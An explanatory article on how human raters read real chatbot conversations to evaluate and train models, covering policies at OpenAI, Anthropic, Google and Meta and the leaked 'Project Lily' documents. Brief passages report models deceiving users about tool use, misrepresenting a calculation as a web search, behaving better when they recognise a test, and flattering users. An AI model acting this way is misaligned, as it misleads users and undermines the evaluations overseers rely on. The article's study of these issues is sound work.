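# How user conversations are rated by people and used to evaluate and train AI chat models

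## What does it mean to rate a chatbot conversation, and why use real ones?

A chat model is a computer program that answers questions and requests in ordinary language. The best-known examples are ChatGPT from OpenAI, Claude from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. The companies store what people type together with the model's replies, and each stored exchange is a user conversation. Paid reviewers read some of these conversations and judge how well the model answered. The companies use those judgements to find out how good a model is and to improve the next one. People also write to chat models about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so strangers can end up reading about private matters.

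### From predicting text to answering people

A chat model begins as a predictor of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing the sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned". At first the model guesses the next word more or less at random. Training on millions of sentences adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until it guesses well. Developers call this stage pre-training. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but its continuation may not help the person who wrote it. For example, it may respond to a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

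Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant that answers as its developer intends. It typically has two steps, according to *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025). In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from judgements about which answers people like better. According to Anthropic's policy on how it trains Claude, the model writes several replies to one prompt, and human reviewers assess them on criteria such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety. Human judgement is one of several inputs, since Anthropic also trains Claude to follow a set of written principles.

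A rater is paid to read a prompt or a conversation and judge the model's replies. Research papers often call raters "labelers" or "annotators". Raters often work for a labelling firm, an outside company that recruits them and supplies their judgements to AI developers. When raters compare several replies to the same prompt, the records of which ones they judged better are called preference data.

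### Measuring a model and changing it

Suppose a user writes, "My landlady, Mrs Keller, is keeping my €900 deposit over a scratch on the floor. How do I get it back?" One reply says the law requires her to return the full amount within fourteen days. Another explains that the rules differ by country, asks where the flat is, and suggests writing to her for an itemised list of the damage. A rater picks the second because the first made up a deadline.

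That choice can be used for evaluation, which means measuring a model without changing it. If the first reply came from the model now in service and the second from its intended successor, the choice counts as one win for the successor. A thousand such choices on a thousand prompts give a win rate, which the company can consider when deciding whether to release the successor.

The company can also use the choice to train a model, which means changing it. It adds the choice to its preference data and uses the whole collection to build a reward model, a second model that scores any reply by how much a rater would probably like it. The company then uses those scores to train the chat model further, and the chat model's answers shift towards the kind that check the facts of a case first.

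Rating for training and rating for evaluation can look identical to the rater. Developers have to separate the two afterwards, because a model tends to do better on prompts it was trained on than on new ones. Sometimes they also ask raters for different things, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) did for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI system. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that raters put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Raters comparing the same two replies could therefore prefer one for training and the other for evaluation.

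The distinction matters less to the tenant than to the engineers, because someone has read about the deposit either way. But training adds the possibility that traces of the text stay in the model.

### Three places to get a prompt

Raters can invent prompts, researchers can take them from public datasets, and a company can draw them from its own users. OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which aimed to make the text predictor GPT-3 follow instructions, used all three. OpenAI announced the result in January 2022, ten months before ChatGPT appeared.

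The project began with invented prompts because GPT-3 was poor at following instructions, so customers seldom typed any. Raters made up some tasks, including some with several worked examples, and based others on uses that customers had named when they applied for access. To protect the applicants, a separate rater first reduced the applications to vague descriptions. The set of example answers that started the training used 11,295 prompts from raters and 1,430 from customers.

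Invented prompts don't expose any user's private life, and developers can write them to test rare or dangerous situations. But they cover only what their writers thought of. The raters' prompts for InstructGPT had a median length of 324 tokens (short chunks of text, often a few characters long), while the customers' had a median of 67. Part of that gap comes from the form that raters filled in, which asked for worked examples, but real users do seem to write shorter prompts than people who write them as a job. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of people who use chatbots to write stories, also found that users repeatedly edited and extended the same prompt, whereas the usual tests of story writing rely on short, fixed prompts such as film synopses.

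The older kind of public dataset collects academic tasks, such as classifying a review or answering a question from a passage. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two such collections, FLAN and T0, and asked raters to compare them with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. The raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version 78% of the time and to the T0 version 79% of the time. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The comparison favoured InstructGPT, which had been trained on prompts from the same source as the test. But that advantage is more or less the argument for using real prompts, because a model does best on the kind of request it was trained on.

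The newer kind of public dataset contains real chats. The main example is WildChat, for which Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gathered a million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts collected. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) credits WildChat with exposing habits such as making ambiguous requests and switching languages mid-prompt. LMSYS-Chat-1M also holds about a million conversations, from public websites where visitors could try 25 different models.

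Anyone can study these collections, which is a large advantage over a company's private logs, but they are skewed. WildChat stops in May 2024, and heavy users dominate it, as *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) points out. The terms of the offer may also have drawn people with sensitive or forbidden requests, as *Trust No Bot* (2024) acknowledges. Consent did not settle the privacy problem either. WildChat's creators used automated procedures to remove names and email addresses, but later researchers still found sensitive details in the published text.

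### Why developers want their own users' conversations

OpenAI tells users in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that its models improve through "exposure to real-world problems and data". The company has an interest in saying so. An experiment by its own researchers, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations after software had removed account details, names, addresses and other details that could identify a person. To forecast how an unreleased model would behave, they cut off conversations with its predecessor at a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. They counted how often it misbehaved, for instance by deceiving the user about a tool it had used, and compared the forecast with what happened after release.

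When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less frequent, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts gave the correct direction 54% of the time for the same categories. Those prompts also came from real users, so the method's advantage came from sampling ordinary use, including dull requests. This helps explain why a company might want many conversations rather than just a few revealing ones.

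Ordinary prompts are also useful because they don't look like a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in real use. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the samples from each conventional test as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. Exam-style formatting made most of the tests recognisable.

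They also tried WildChat, a set of older public chats, as a substitute for the private logs. Forecasts from WildChat were less accurate but still useful, missing the true rates by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent OpenAI conversations.

Overall, the method did no better than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It also underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. For privacy, it matters more that AI models did the grading. The experiment makes a good case for testing on real conversations, but it leaves open whether people outside the company need to read them.

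### Where InstructGPT's prompts and raters came from

Most of InstructGPT's customer prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models directly. Ouyang and colleagues left out prompts from customers' finished products because informed consent was easier to get on the Playground, where an alert appeared every time a user switched to an InstructGPT model, warning that prompts could be used for training. They capped the number of prompts at 200 per user ID (in the paper's appendix, the limit is roughly 200 per organisation) so that a few busy customers would not dominate the data. They also drew the training and test prompts from different customers.

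The paper reports that the team filtered personal identifiers out of the training prompts. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), says that human annotators did the filtering. The annotators therefore saw the names they removed, although the model never trained on them.

The raters were about 40 contractors whom OpenAI hired through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a labelling firm. OpenAI chose them partly for their skill at spotting sensitive material. The same team produced the training data and carried out the main evaluations. Among the 19 who answered a demographic survey, the largest groups were Filipino (22%), Bangladeshi (22%) and American (17%). The raters agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. They had to guess what users meant from the prompt alone, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they may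 have guessed wrong.

Real prompts contained sensitive content more often. In the reward model's data, where four in five training prompts came from customers, 6.9% was labelled as sensitive. In the example answers, where nearly nine in ten prompts came from raters, 0.9% was. The labelling was incomplete, so the exact ratio is unreliable, but one would expect real prompts to include more sensitive content.

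The method spread because raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and still preferred them when they came from a version of InstructGPT less than a hundredth of GPT-3's size.

### From the Playground to everybody

Human review has since reached consumer chat services. OpenAI says it trains on individual users' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, and on business customers' conversations only if they opt in. In September 2026, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read and rate real ChatGPT conversations. Anthropic confirmed to Cox that it also uses human review. The Playground's users saw a warning on the screen and were mostly trying out a tool, whereas ChatGPT has more than 900 million users, some of whom treat it as a therapist or a friend.

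The risks fall on three groups of people. The first is informed users, who chat after seeing a notice that a person may read their conversations. InstructGPT's customers come close, although their alert covered training and not human readers. Gemini users also come close, since Gemini carries a line about human review of some saved chats (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Informed users still may not know who the reader is or how much else that reader can see.

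Uninformed users believe that only a machine will read what they write. Cox thinks most ChatGPT users are probably in this group. A worker on the project supports his judgement, but it isn't based on a survey. OpenAI did not answer when he asked where it tells users about human readers, but pointed to a help page after his article came out. The line between informed and uninformed users is blurry because it's unclear whether a help page that few people open is enough to inform them.

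Mentioned persons never used the service. They appear in someone else's conversation, as Mrs Keller does in her tenant's. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses "non-user" for a wider group that includes them. Users can bring other people into a conversation without gossiping about them. One of the sample prompts that OpenAI's researchers wrote to imitate real InstructGPT requests contains a pasted email and a request for a detailed reply. The sender of such an email has no say in where it goes. Anthropic lets people without an account ask it to disclose or delete their data, within limits that depend on where they live, but Mrs Keller would first have to find out that her tenant had written about her.

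## How does a conversation travel from a user to a rater?

The company stores a conversation, checks the user's settings, selects the conversation from a very large pool, removes some identifying details and sends it to a rater as a task. The ratings go back to the company, which may keep a copy of the conversation for years.

Most public evidence about how a conversation gets from a user to a rater comes from the companies' own help pages and privacy notices, which describe what a company may do but seldom how often it does it. In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026), a law professor, compared the policies and screens of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026. All five providers trained on consumer chats by default and reserved the right to have people read them. Christakis worked from public documents and did not audit the companies'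 systems. The order of the steps is also partly guesswork, because the companies describe them on separate pages.

### Storage and the check of the settings

The stored record can hold much more than the words a user typed. According to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, Google collects prompts, uploaded files, transcripts of spoken chats and content from connected services such as email. It also collects device information and a rough location, which it widens before storage to an area of more than three square kilometres with at least 1,000 users. If the tenant from the earlier example asked Gemini to find emails from his landlady, Mrs Keller, her words could become part of the record. OpenAI keeps ChatGPT content on its own systems and those of its service providers, "in the US and around the world".

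The company then has to check whether the user allows it to improve its models with the conversation. In ChatGPT, users control this with the "Improve the model for everyone" switch, which is on by default for the Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. Turning it off applies to every device where the user is signed in, but for someone without an account it applies only to that browser. Voice mode has a separate switch, and so does Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for extra context from a programmer's working environment. Parents can also manage the choice for a linked teenager's account.

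Gemini users who turn off the "Keep activity" switch keep their future chats out of training and away from the reviewers who help improve Google's services. But those chats also disappear from their history, and Gemini loses its connection to some other apps, including Google Workspace. ChatGPT users can opt out of training and keep their history. Christakis recommends that all providers separate the choice to save history from the choice to allow training. This seems right, since users may want to keep their old chats without having them used to train a model.

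OpenAI's opt-in rule for business customers also covers education and healthcare workspaces and the API (which other companies use to build products on its models). Some API customers get free use in return for sharing their data. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes an allowance of up to a million tokens a day on larger models and ten million on smaller ones.

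### How do companies choose which conversations to review?

Google's notice refers to "a subset" of chats, and OpenAI refers to "select portions" of content. Neither gives a number, a percentage or a method of selection. Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* describes the review of Claude conversations but also gives no figure.

Cox's report of hundreds of contractors allows a rough estimate of how many conversations people read. If 500 contractors each read 40 conversations a day, five days a week, they would read 100,000 a week, or about one for every 9,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. The figures of 500 and 40 are invented and could be several times too high or too low. But they show how millions of people a year could have a conversation read by a stranger, even if the chance for any particular conversation is tiny.

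That average chance would also be misleading if the company doesn't sample at random. A company might look for conversations that users disliked, or for ones on a topic the model handles badly. Cox found contractors working to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree, and to stop it presenting itself as human. For that work, a conversation with a lonely person is more useful than a request for a pasta recipe. If OpenAI selects conversations this way, the most personal ones would reach raters more often than their share of all chats suggests. OpenAI hasn't published enough to confirm or rule this out. Its researchers reported a cap on prompts per user for InstructGPT, but its help pages on ChatGPT don't mention one.

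### Filtering and packaging

Before review, companies can protect a conversation by detaching it from the user's account and by removing personal identifiers from the text. Detaching it removes the tenant's email address as a label, but "Mrs Keller" remains wherever he typed her name.

Anthropic commits to automatically separating conversations from the user ID "before any review" and to using software to filter or obscure sensitive data. Google detaches chats from the account before sending them to service providers, but it doesn't mention removing names from the text in its explanation of how it protects privacy during human review. It may also keep related data with a reviewed chat, such as the user's language, device type and location information.

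OpenAI told Cox that it tries to remove personal information before prompts reach reviewers, but acknowledged that sensitive details can get through. The reviewers don't see usernames. On its help page, OpenAI promises only to reduce the personal information in its training datasets before it trains on them. It could keep that promise even if a person read the text before it was filtered, as happened with InstructGPT, where annotators did the filtering. None of the three companies relies on filters alone. OpenAI and Google ask users not to enter sensitive or confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, and Anthropic advises care with health records, passwords and bank details.

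Packaging is the least documented step. OpenAI's phrase "select portions of content" could mean excerpts from conversations or a selection of whole ones. Cox's documents partly resolve this by showing that reviewers can receive whole conversations. Google is more specific about attachments. When "Keep activity" is on, human reviewers use photos that users share with Gemini to help improve Google's services. Trained reviewers also look at the screenshots that Gemini takes while it operates other apps on an Android phone, which can include anything visible in the app. None of the three companies explains whether a task also includes the memory summary, the notes that a chat service keeps about a user from earlier conversations. If it does, a rater could see the tenant's question about a deposit together with facts the tenant mentioned months before.

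### Who receives the task?

OpenAI and Google both say that people outside the company may read chats. OpenAI lets authorised staff and service providers open user content to investigate abuse or security incidents, to give support, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. It sends some content to service providers for "data annotation", which is the rating work. OpenAI logs all access, binds the providers to confidentiality and requires authorised personnel to take privacy training. These controls are sensible, but users cannot check them or see the log. Google uses "trained reviewers from our service providers". It promises to detach the chats it sends to those providers from users' accounts, but that promise doesn't cover its own employees.

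Anthropic's position is less clear. On its page about sensitive data, it limits access to "a small number of personnel involved in model training". On another help page, it says that by default its employees cannot access conversations unless a user agrees to share one as feedback or staff need to enforce the usage policy. That page doesn't mention access for model training. The two statements could both be true if the first covers copies detached from the user's ID and the second covers conversations that still carry it, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Its policy on training allows it to disclose personal data to its service providers for purposes such as research and data processing, but doesn't mention labelling firms. A Claude user can't tell from these statements whether Anthropic's reviewers include outside contractors.

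Meta uses contractors and sometimes deliberately gives them personal information. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that Meta intentionally limits what personal information contractors see. For personalisation projects, however, it permits them to access "certain personal information". A rater can hardly judge whether a reply suits a particular person without knowing something about that person. A better filter therefore wouldn't remove the exposure, because the task requires personal details.

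### The ratings come back and the copy stays

Google's reviewers judge whether replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve later answers. Anthropic may use the same training material at more than one stage, and again for newer models, so a company can keep using a conversation long after it took place.

The service provider may also hold a copy. Anthropic states that it and its service providers will delete or anonymize personal data once Anthropic no longer requires it. OpenAI's help page on consumer data gives no deadline for providers to delete the data they receive.

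The main rules for consumer services, as they stood in the second half of 2026, were these:

| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Use for improving models** | On by default | On unless the user switches it off, though users see the choice on a screen | On by default |
| **What the company leaves out** | Business, education, healthcare and API accounts, unless the organisation opts in; temporary chats | Commercial plans and the API; incognito chats | Temporary chats; separate terms may apply to work and school accounts |
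| **Ordinary retention** | Up to 30 days after the user deletes a chat | 30 days if the user refuses training; a deleted chat leaves storage within 30 days | 18 months, which the user can change to 3 months, 36 months or no limit |
| **Retention of copies for training or review** | No end date given for detached copies | Up to 5 years in de-identified form; 5 years for feedback | Up to 3 years for reviewed chats, even after the user deletes them |
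| **Temporary chats** | Up to 30 days | Not used to improve Claude | 72 hours |
| **May service providers read chats?** | Yes, including for data annotation | The policy allows disclosure to service providers but doesn't mention rating | Yes |

In a 2025 Stanford study that Christakis cites, Jennifer King and colleagues examined the privacy policies of six American developers. All six, including Meta and Microsoft, trained on consumer chats by default, and some kept the data indefinitely.

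### Anthropic's change of terms in August 2025

Anthropic used to have the strictest rule of the three. Under an older version of its *Privacy Policy*, it trained on a conversation only if the user reported it, for example through the feedback buttons, if the user opted in, or if the company flagged it for a safety review. On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* that it would train on chats and coding sessions from the Free, Pro and Max plans if users allowed it. It argued that the data would improve Claude's coding and reasoning, and would make its detection of harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations.

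Existing users saw a pop-up and had to make a choice by a deadline to continue using Claude. Anthropic first set the deadline for 28 September and then moved it to 8 October, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. The new terms covered only new chats and old ones that users resumed. Users who agreed let Anthropic store their chats for up to five years, while the 30-day period continued for those who refused. The five-year period also applied to feedback, which Anthropic was keeping for ten years in 2024.

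Accounts differ on whether this is a setting that users switch on or one they must switch off. Anthropic describes it as a choice, and its policy on training still refers to users who have "opted into" it. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, Wheeler (2025) described the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. She writes for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to online terms. ConductAtlas, another tracker, likewise summarises the policy in force since July 2026 as allowing Anthropic to train on conversations unless the user opts out. According to a news report carried by techyes at the time of the change, clicking "Accept" was enough for training to begin.

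The trackers' reading is more convincing, because a setting is an opt-out if users can accept the terms, leave the switch alone and have their conversations used for training. But Anthropic put the choice on a screen that every existing user had to pass, and new users see it when they sign up. People are more likely to notice it than ChatGPT's switch, which is in a settings menu.

### What an opt-out doesn't cover

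An opt-out mostly affects future training. OpenAI promises not to train on new conversations once a user opts out. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, Anthropic also stops using the user's stored chats in future training. But the data remains in any training that has already started and in models it has already trained.

Opting out also doesn't withdraw a copy that the company has already detached from the account. Google says it keeps chats that service providers have reviewed for up to three years, even if users delete their activity, because those chats are no longer connected to the account. OpenAI deletes cleared chats within 30 days unless it has already de-identified and detached them, or has to keep them for security or legal reasons. Detaching a conversation protects the user by hiding whose it was, but also makes it hard for the company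 to find when the user wants it deleted. Anthropic also de-identifies the copies it keeps for five years. It promises not to use deleted conversations for future training but doesn't explain how it finds the detached copies.

Safety review continues even if the user opts out. Automated systems look for signs of abuse, and Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company may use flagged conversations to train the models its safety team works with. Google may have human reviewers read chats to protect its users and the public even when "Keep activity" is off or the chat is temporary. OpenAI's opt-out removes only one of its four reasons for opening a conversation, so the company can still open one to investigate abuse, provide support or handle legal matters. There is a good case for this exception, because otherwise anyone planning a fraud could avoid scrutiny by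 changing a setting. But a person may also read the conversations of a user who has opted out and writes about suicide or violence, perhaps as a victim or a novelist. The companies don't publish how often this happens to harmless conversations.

OpenAI may train on content from sessions in Daybreak, a programme that gives selected users access for sensitive security work, even if the user has switched training off. Google can turn chats into anonymised data to improve its services regardless of the user's settings.

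### A thumbs-down after opting out

Feedback is the exception that ordinary users are most likely to trigger by accident. Suppose the tenant turns off "Improve the model for everyone" on 1 March. On 10 March he asks ChatGPT about his €900 deposit. He pastes in an email from Mrs Keller that contains her phone number, and says he needs the money soon because he is about to have an operation. After a dozen messages, ChatGPT drafts a letter with the wrong date, and he presses thumbs-down.

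He meant to complain about one date, but under its rule OpenAI may now train on the entire conversation, including Mrs Keller's email and the mention of his operation. His setting remains off, and his other conversations are still excluded from training.

It is less clear whether a rater may read the conversation. OpenAI's feedback rule covers training, while under its page on human access, people may open content to improve models "unless you have opted out". The tenant has opted out but has also pressed the button, and OpenAI doesn't explain which takes precedence. Human review would be a natural use of a complaint, so he would be unwise to assume that nobody will read it.

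On 11 March the tenant changes his mind and deletes the chat. It should disappear within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already detached it from his account, in which case the detached copy may stay. OpenAI doesn't publish how soon it detaches conversations, so he can't find out whether he deleted the chat in time.

With Gemini, the same click could send more data. When "Keep activity" is off and a user sends feedback, Google collects the user's chats from the last 24 hours as context, along with uploads and data from connected apps. If the tenant had asked about his operation in a separate chat that morning, Google could collect that chat too. Google says that specially trained teams review this material, and it may keep reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the account. With Claude, the five-year period would apply to the feedback.

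The companies have a reasonable argument for collecting context, because an engineer can learn almost nothing from a thumbs-down alone. The wrong date in the letter may come from something the tenant wrote ten messages earlier. But that is a reason to ask him to share the conversation when he clicks, and OpenAI already does something similar for businesses. In the Playground, the thumbs-down button appears only if the organisation's account owner has enabled feedback sharing, and clicking it lets the user choose whether to send the conversation up to that point. In consumer ChatGPT, by contrast, clicking the button overrides the user's setting.

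Christakis found that at least two of the five services let a single click override an opt-out "silently", and he recommends that providers end the practice. That word may not fit every case, since OpenAI's help pages show a ChatGPT feedback form with a notice that OpenAI may train on the current chat. But even a careful reader could miss the feedback exception, because OpenAI publishes two versions of *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The help centre version explains the exception, but the policy site version, which OpenAI updated in March 2026, describes the opt-out without mentioning it.

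## What do raters see and do?

The companies' help pages don't describe what a rater sees on screen. Leaked documents describe part of it for ChatGPT. Cox used them for his report on Project Lily, OpenAI's internal name for the work of its hundreds of ChatGPT raters. The technology news site 404 Media published the report on 14 September 2026. For Meta's chatbots, the main evidence is interviews with four contractors, which Business Insider published in August 2025.

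Cox saw instruction guides, Slack channels, the rating system and several real prompts, and he spoke to a person who works with the prompts. This is good evidence of how the task works, but much weaker evidence of how often a rater comes across something private. OpenAI's reply to him confirms that contractors receive users' conversations.

### A rater's screen in Project Lily

A rater starts at a dashboard, chooses a task and sees a user's prompt or whole conversation, without the username. A "user memories summary" sometimes appears above the prompt. It describes what the person has used ChatGPT for before and, in some cases, where they may live. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that the summary can also include hobbies.

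So at least some raters see a memory summary. A rater might see the tenant's question about the €900 deposit below a note saying that he is a nurse in Leipzig, sings in a choir and asked last month about getting divorced. He mentioned none of that in the conversation about the deposit, and he may have forgotten ever telling ChatGPT.

In some of the prompts that Cox saw, users asked ChatGPT to keep the content to itself. They evidently didn't expect a person to read it. Cox rightly quoted none of the prompts, to protect his sources, so the public can't judge how sensitive they were. OpenAI binds its service providers to confidentiality, but users' prompts still reached a journalist, and they could have reached someone who would misuse them in the same way.

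Project Lily is also separate from OpenAI's safety reviews, in which staff look at the chats of users who seem to be planning to hurt someone. A user who knew only about those reviews could reasonably conclude that nobody would read a question about a deposit.

### From one prompt to four scores

The rater reads the prompt, writes a short summary of what the user seems to want, and then judges a set of replies. According to *Tus conversaciones con ChatGPT no son privadas* (Miranda, 2026), the rater gets four replies to the same prompt and must mark at least three passages in each, explaining what is good or bad about them. The rater then scores each reply from 1 (useless) to 7 (could hardly be better).

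The summary probably helps because it makes raters decide what the user meant before a well-written reply can sway them. InstructGPT's raters also had to guess at users' intentions, and writing the guess down at least lets someone else check it. But the summary can also contain personal details. If a rater writes "wants his deposit back from Mrs Keller before his operation", OpenAI would have to filter the summary to remove the name, even if it had already filtered the conversation.

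The table shows how a rater might score four invented replies to the tenant. It gives each reply one mark, although a real task would need three per reply.

| Reply | What the rater might mark | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "You're completely right, and she is behaving outrageously. Demand all of it." | Takes the tenant's side without asking about the scratch | 2 |
| "I know what that's like. Losing a deposit is awful!" | Claims an experience that a model can't have had | 3 |
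| "The law requires her to return the full amount within fourteen days." | Answers directly and clearly | 5 |
| "The rules differ by country. Where is the flat? You could already ask her for an itemised list of the damage." | Asks for the missing fact and offers a practical step | 6 |

One conversation therefore produces a summary, at least twelve marked passages with reasons, and four scores. If the four scores are all different, they also show which reply the rater thought was better in each of the six possible pairs (4 × 3 ÷ 2). Getting this much information from one prompt helps explain why a company would pay people to read so slowly.

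The fourteen-day deadline in the third reply is made up, but a rater who doesn't know German tenancy law could give the reply a 5 in good faith. In the guide that Cox quotes, an excellent response provides "helpful and accurate assistance". But according to Tech Times UK, raters on the project don't grade accuracy beyond flagging obvious mistakes. The publication infers that other teams check the facts. The scores mostly measure whether a reply fits the request and has the right tone.

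Much of the guidance is about tone. Raters look for condescension, stock phrases typical of AI writing, and emojis that don't suit the conversation. They also check whether ChatGPT presents itself as a person. It may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like". The style should also be "appropriately warm", so raters have to distinguish sympathy for the user's situation from a claim to have lived through it. "That sounds stressful" would presumably pass, since it makes no claim about ChatGPT's own life.

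Flattery is harder to spot and can do more harm. Several lawsuits allege that GPT-4o, an earlier and overly flattering model, contributed to users' suicides. A paid stranger may be better placed than the user to notice flattery, because people who enjoy being agreed with have little reason to complain. But nobody can recognise it from the reply alone. "You're completely right" is a fair answer to a tenant who is right. To judge whether it is flattery, the rater needs to know what the tenant believes, what he left out and perhaps how upset he is. This is a reason to show raters whole conversations, but it applies most strongly to those that users would least like to share.

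### How careful are the raters?

One Project Lily rater called the work "very rote" and said the rules kept changing and often clashed. The job paid more than $50 an hour, which was high for the kind of work Tech Times UK describes. Good pay should attract capable people, but it can't make up for contradictory instructions. If the rule about warmth changes, the same reply may get a 6 before the change and a 4 after it.

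A week after the Project Lily report, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that some contractors on OpenAI projects had submitted AI-written work and that several had lost their jobs for it. Cox had new internal documents and had spoken to three contractors, two of whom worked for Mercor, a labelling firm. One contractor admitted to using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. Mercor responded that its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

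According to one of the documents, these projects can include more than ten thousand contractors. That figure covers several kinds of work, so it isn't a count of the people who read ChatGPT conversations. Project Lily appears to be one part of a much larger operation.

Some contractors check other contractors' work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words, too many dashes and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use software that claims to detect AI writing, which their guidance describes as unreliable. They are also not allowed to tell the people they check which signs they noticed, or to use AI themselves, even for translation or grammar. In Slack, contractors post examples of suspicious work and ask one another whether it came from an AI.

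These checks protect the quality of the ratings, but they may reduce users' privacy. A checker presumably has to read the prompt to judge whether a rating makes sense, so two people may read a conversation. If someone posts an example in Slack with the prompt attached, many more can read it. The ban on AI tools helps users, because a rater who pastes a conversation into another company's chatbot for a quick critique sends it outside the systems that OpenAI controls. Cox doesn't report a case of this, but it would be an easy shortcut for someone already breaking the rule.

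A fourth contractor, who had worked on models for various AI companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. It isn't clear whether this person ever rated ChatGPT conversations. The interviews also don't show how common any of this is. One contractor said "tons" of people had been caught among thousands, but that is an impression. The justification for letting a stranger read a private conversation is the value of human judgement. When the rater clicks at random or lets an AI do the work, the user loses privacy without anyone getting that judgement.

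### OpenAI's reply and what remains unknown

OpenAI told Cox that it uses a version of its Privacy Filter model to remove personal information before conversations reach the contractors. On its page about the model, OpenAI acknowledges that the filter can miss "uncommon identifiers or ambiguous private references" and can remove too much or too little when it has little context, especially in short texts.

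The filter should catch "Mrs Keller" fairly easily. "The woman who runs the bakery under my flat" is harder, because it identifies one person without naming her. Memory summaries may also be difficult, since they are likely to be short notes with little surrounding text. OpenAI's reply referred to users' conversations, so it is unclear whether the filter processes the summaries.

Raters are the next safeguard. Under one of the guides, they must escalate tasks that contain personal information or raise potential safety concerns. This is sensible, because a person can catch what the software missed and OpenAI could use the reports to improve the filter. But by then the rater has already read the text. It's also unclear how raters should apply the rule when the task itself supplies personal context. If the summary places the tenant in Leipzig, for example, the rater has to decide whether to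 report that detail as a leak or use it as background.

The leaked material doesn't establish how many conversations people have read. Cox calls the flow "massive", and Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two users allege the number is in the millions in a proposed class action. OpenAI could afford to have a million conversations read, but whether it has done so is unknown. If a rater reads 40 conversations in an eight-hour day, as guessed earlier, each takes twelve minutes. At $50 an hour, that is about $10 in pay per conversation, or about $10 million for a million conversations.

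The filter's failure rate is also unknown. Some of the prompts Cox saw contained sensitive or personal information, so the filter doesn't remove everything users would want removed. But a few prompts from a source aren't enough to estimate a rate, because a source who wants to expose a problem may well choose the worst examples. Some of what got through may not have been a technical failure either. A filter that looks for personal identifiers could work as intended and still leave in an account of a miscarriage, which is extremely sensitive even if it contains no name, address or number.

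Cox also didn't report any case of a rater identifying a user. This is mildly reassuring. Most raters have no motive to look for anyone and have other tasks to finish. But the lack of a known case isn't strong evidence that it never happens, because a rater who recognised a neighbour would have little reason to admit it, and the neighbour would have no way to find out.

### What Anthropic confirmed

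The human review that Anthropic confirmed to Cox applies to users who switch the setting on, according to Constantin, and Anthropic removes account identifiers before the review. This is less than the leak reveals about OpenAI. Anthropic's confirmation doesn't cover how many raters it has, whether they see whole conversations or whether they receive anything like a memory summary.

Removing account identifiers protects users about as much as leaving the username off OpenAI's dashboard does. More is known about OpenAI because someone leaked its documents, so the leak is not evidence that Claude users are less exposed than ChatGPT users.

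### Meta's contractors

Meta's raters describe more direct exposure. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contractors, who found the work through Alignerr and Outlier, platforms that recruit people to help train AI. Scale AI, the labelling firm that also supplied raters for InstructGPT, owns Outlier.

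The contractors reported seeing users' real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Many users wrote to Meta's AI as they would to a friend or a romantic partner, and some sent selfies or explicit photos. The contractors also said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other Silicon Valley companies.

That comparison is useful because the four people who made it could compare several clients' projects, but they saw only a small part of a large programme and were relying on memory. Meta's chatbots may also attract more personal conversations, since people reach them through Facebook and Instagram, where they already talk to friends. The difference could come from weaker filtering, more personal conversations or both.

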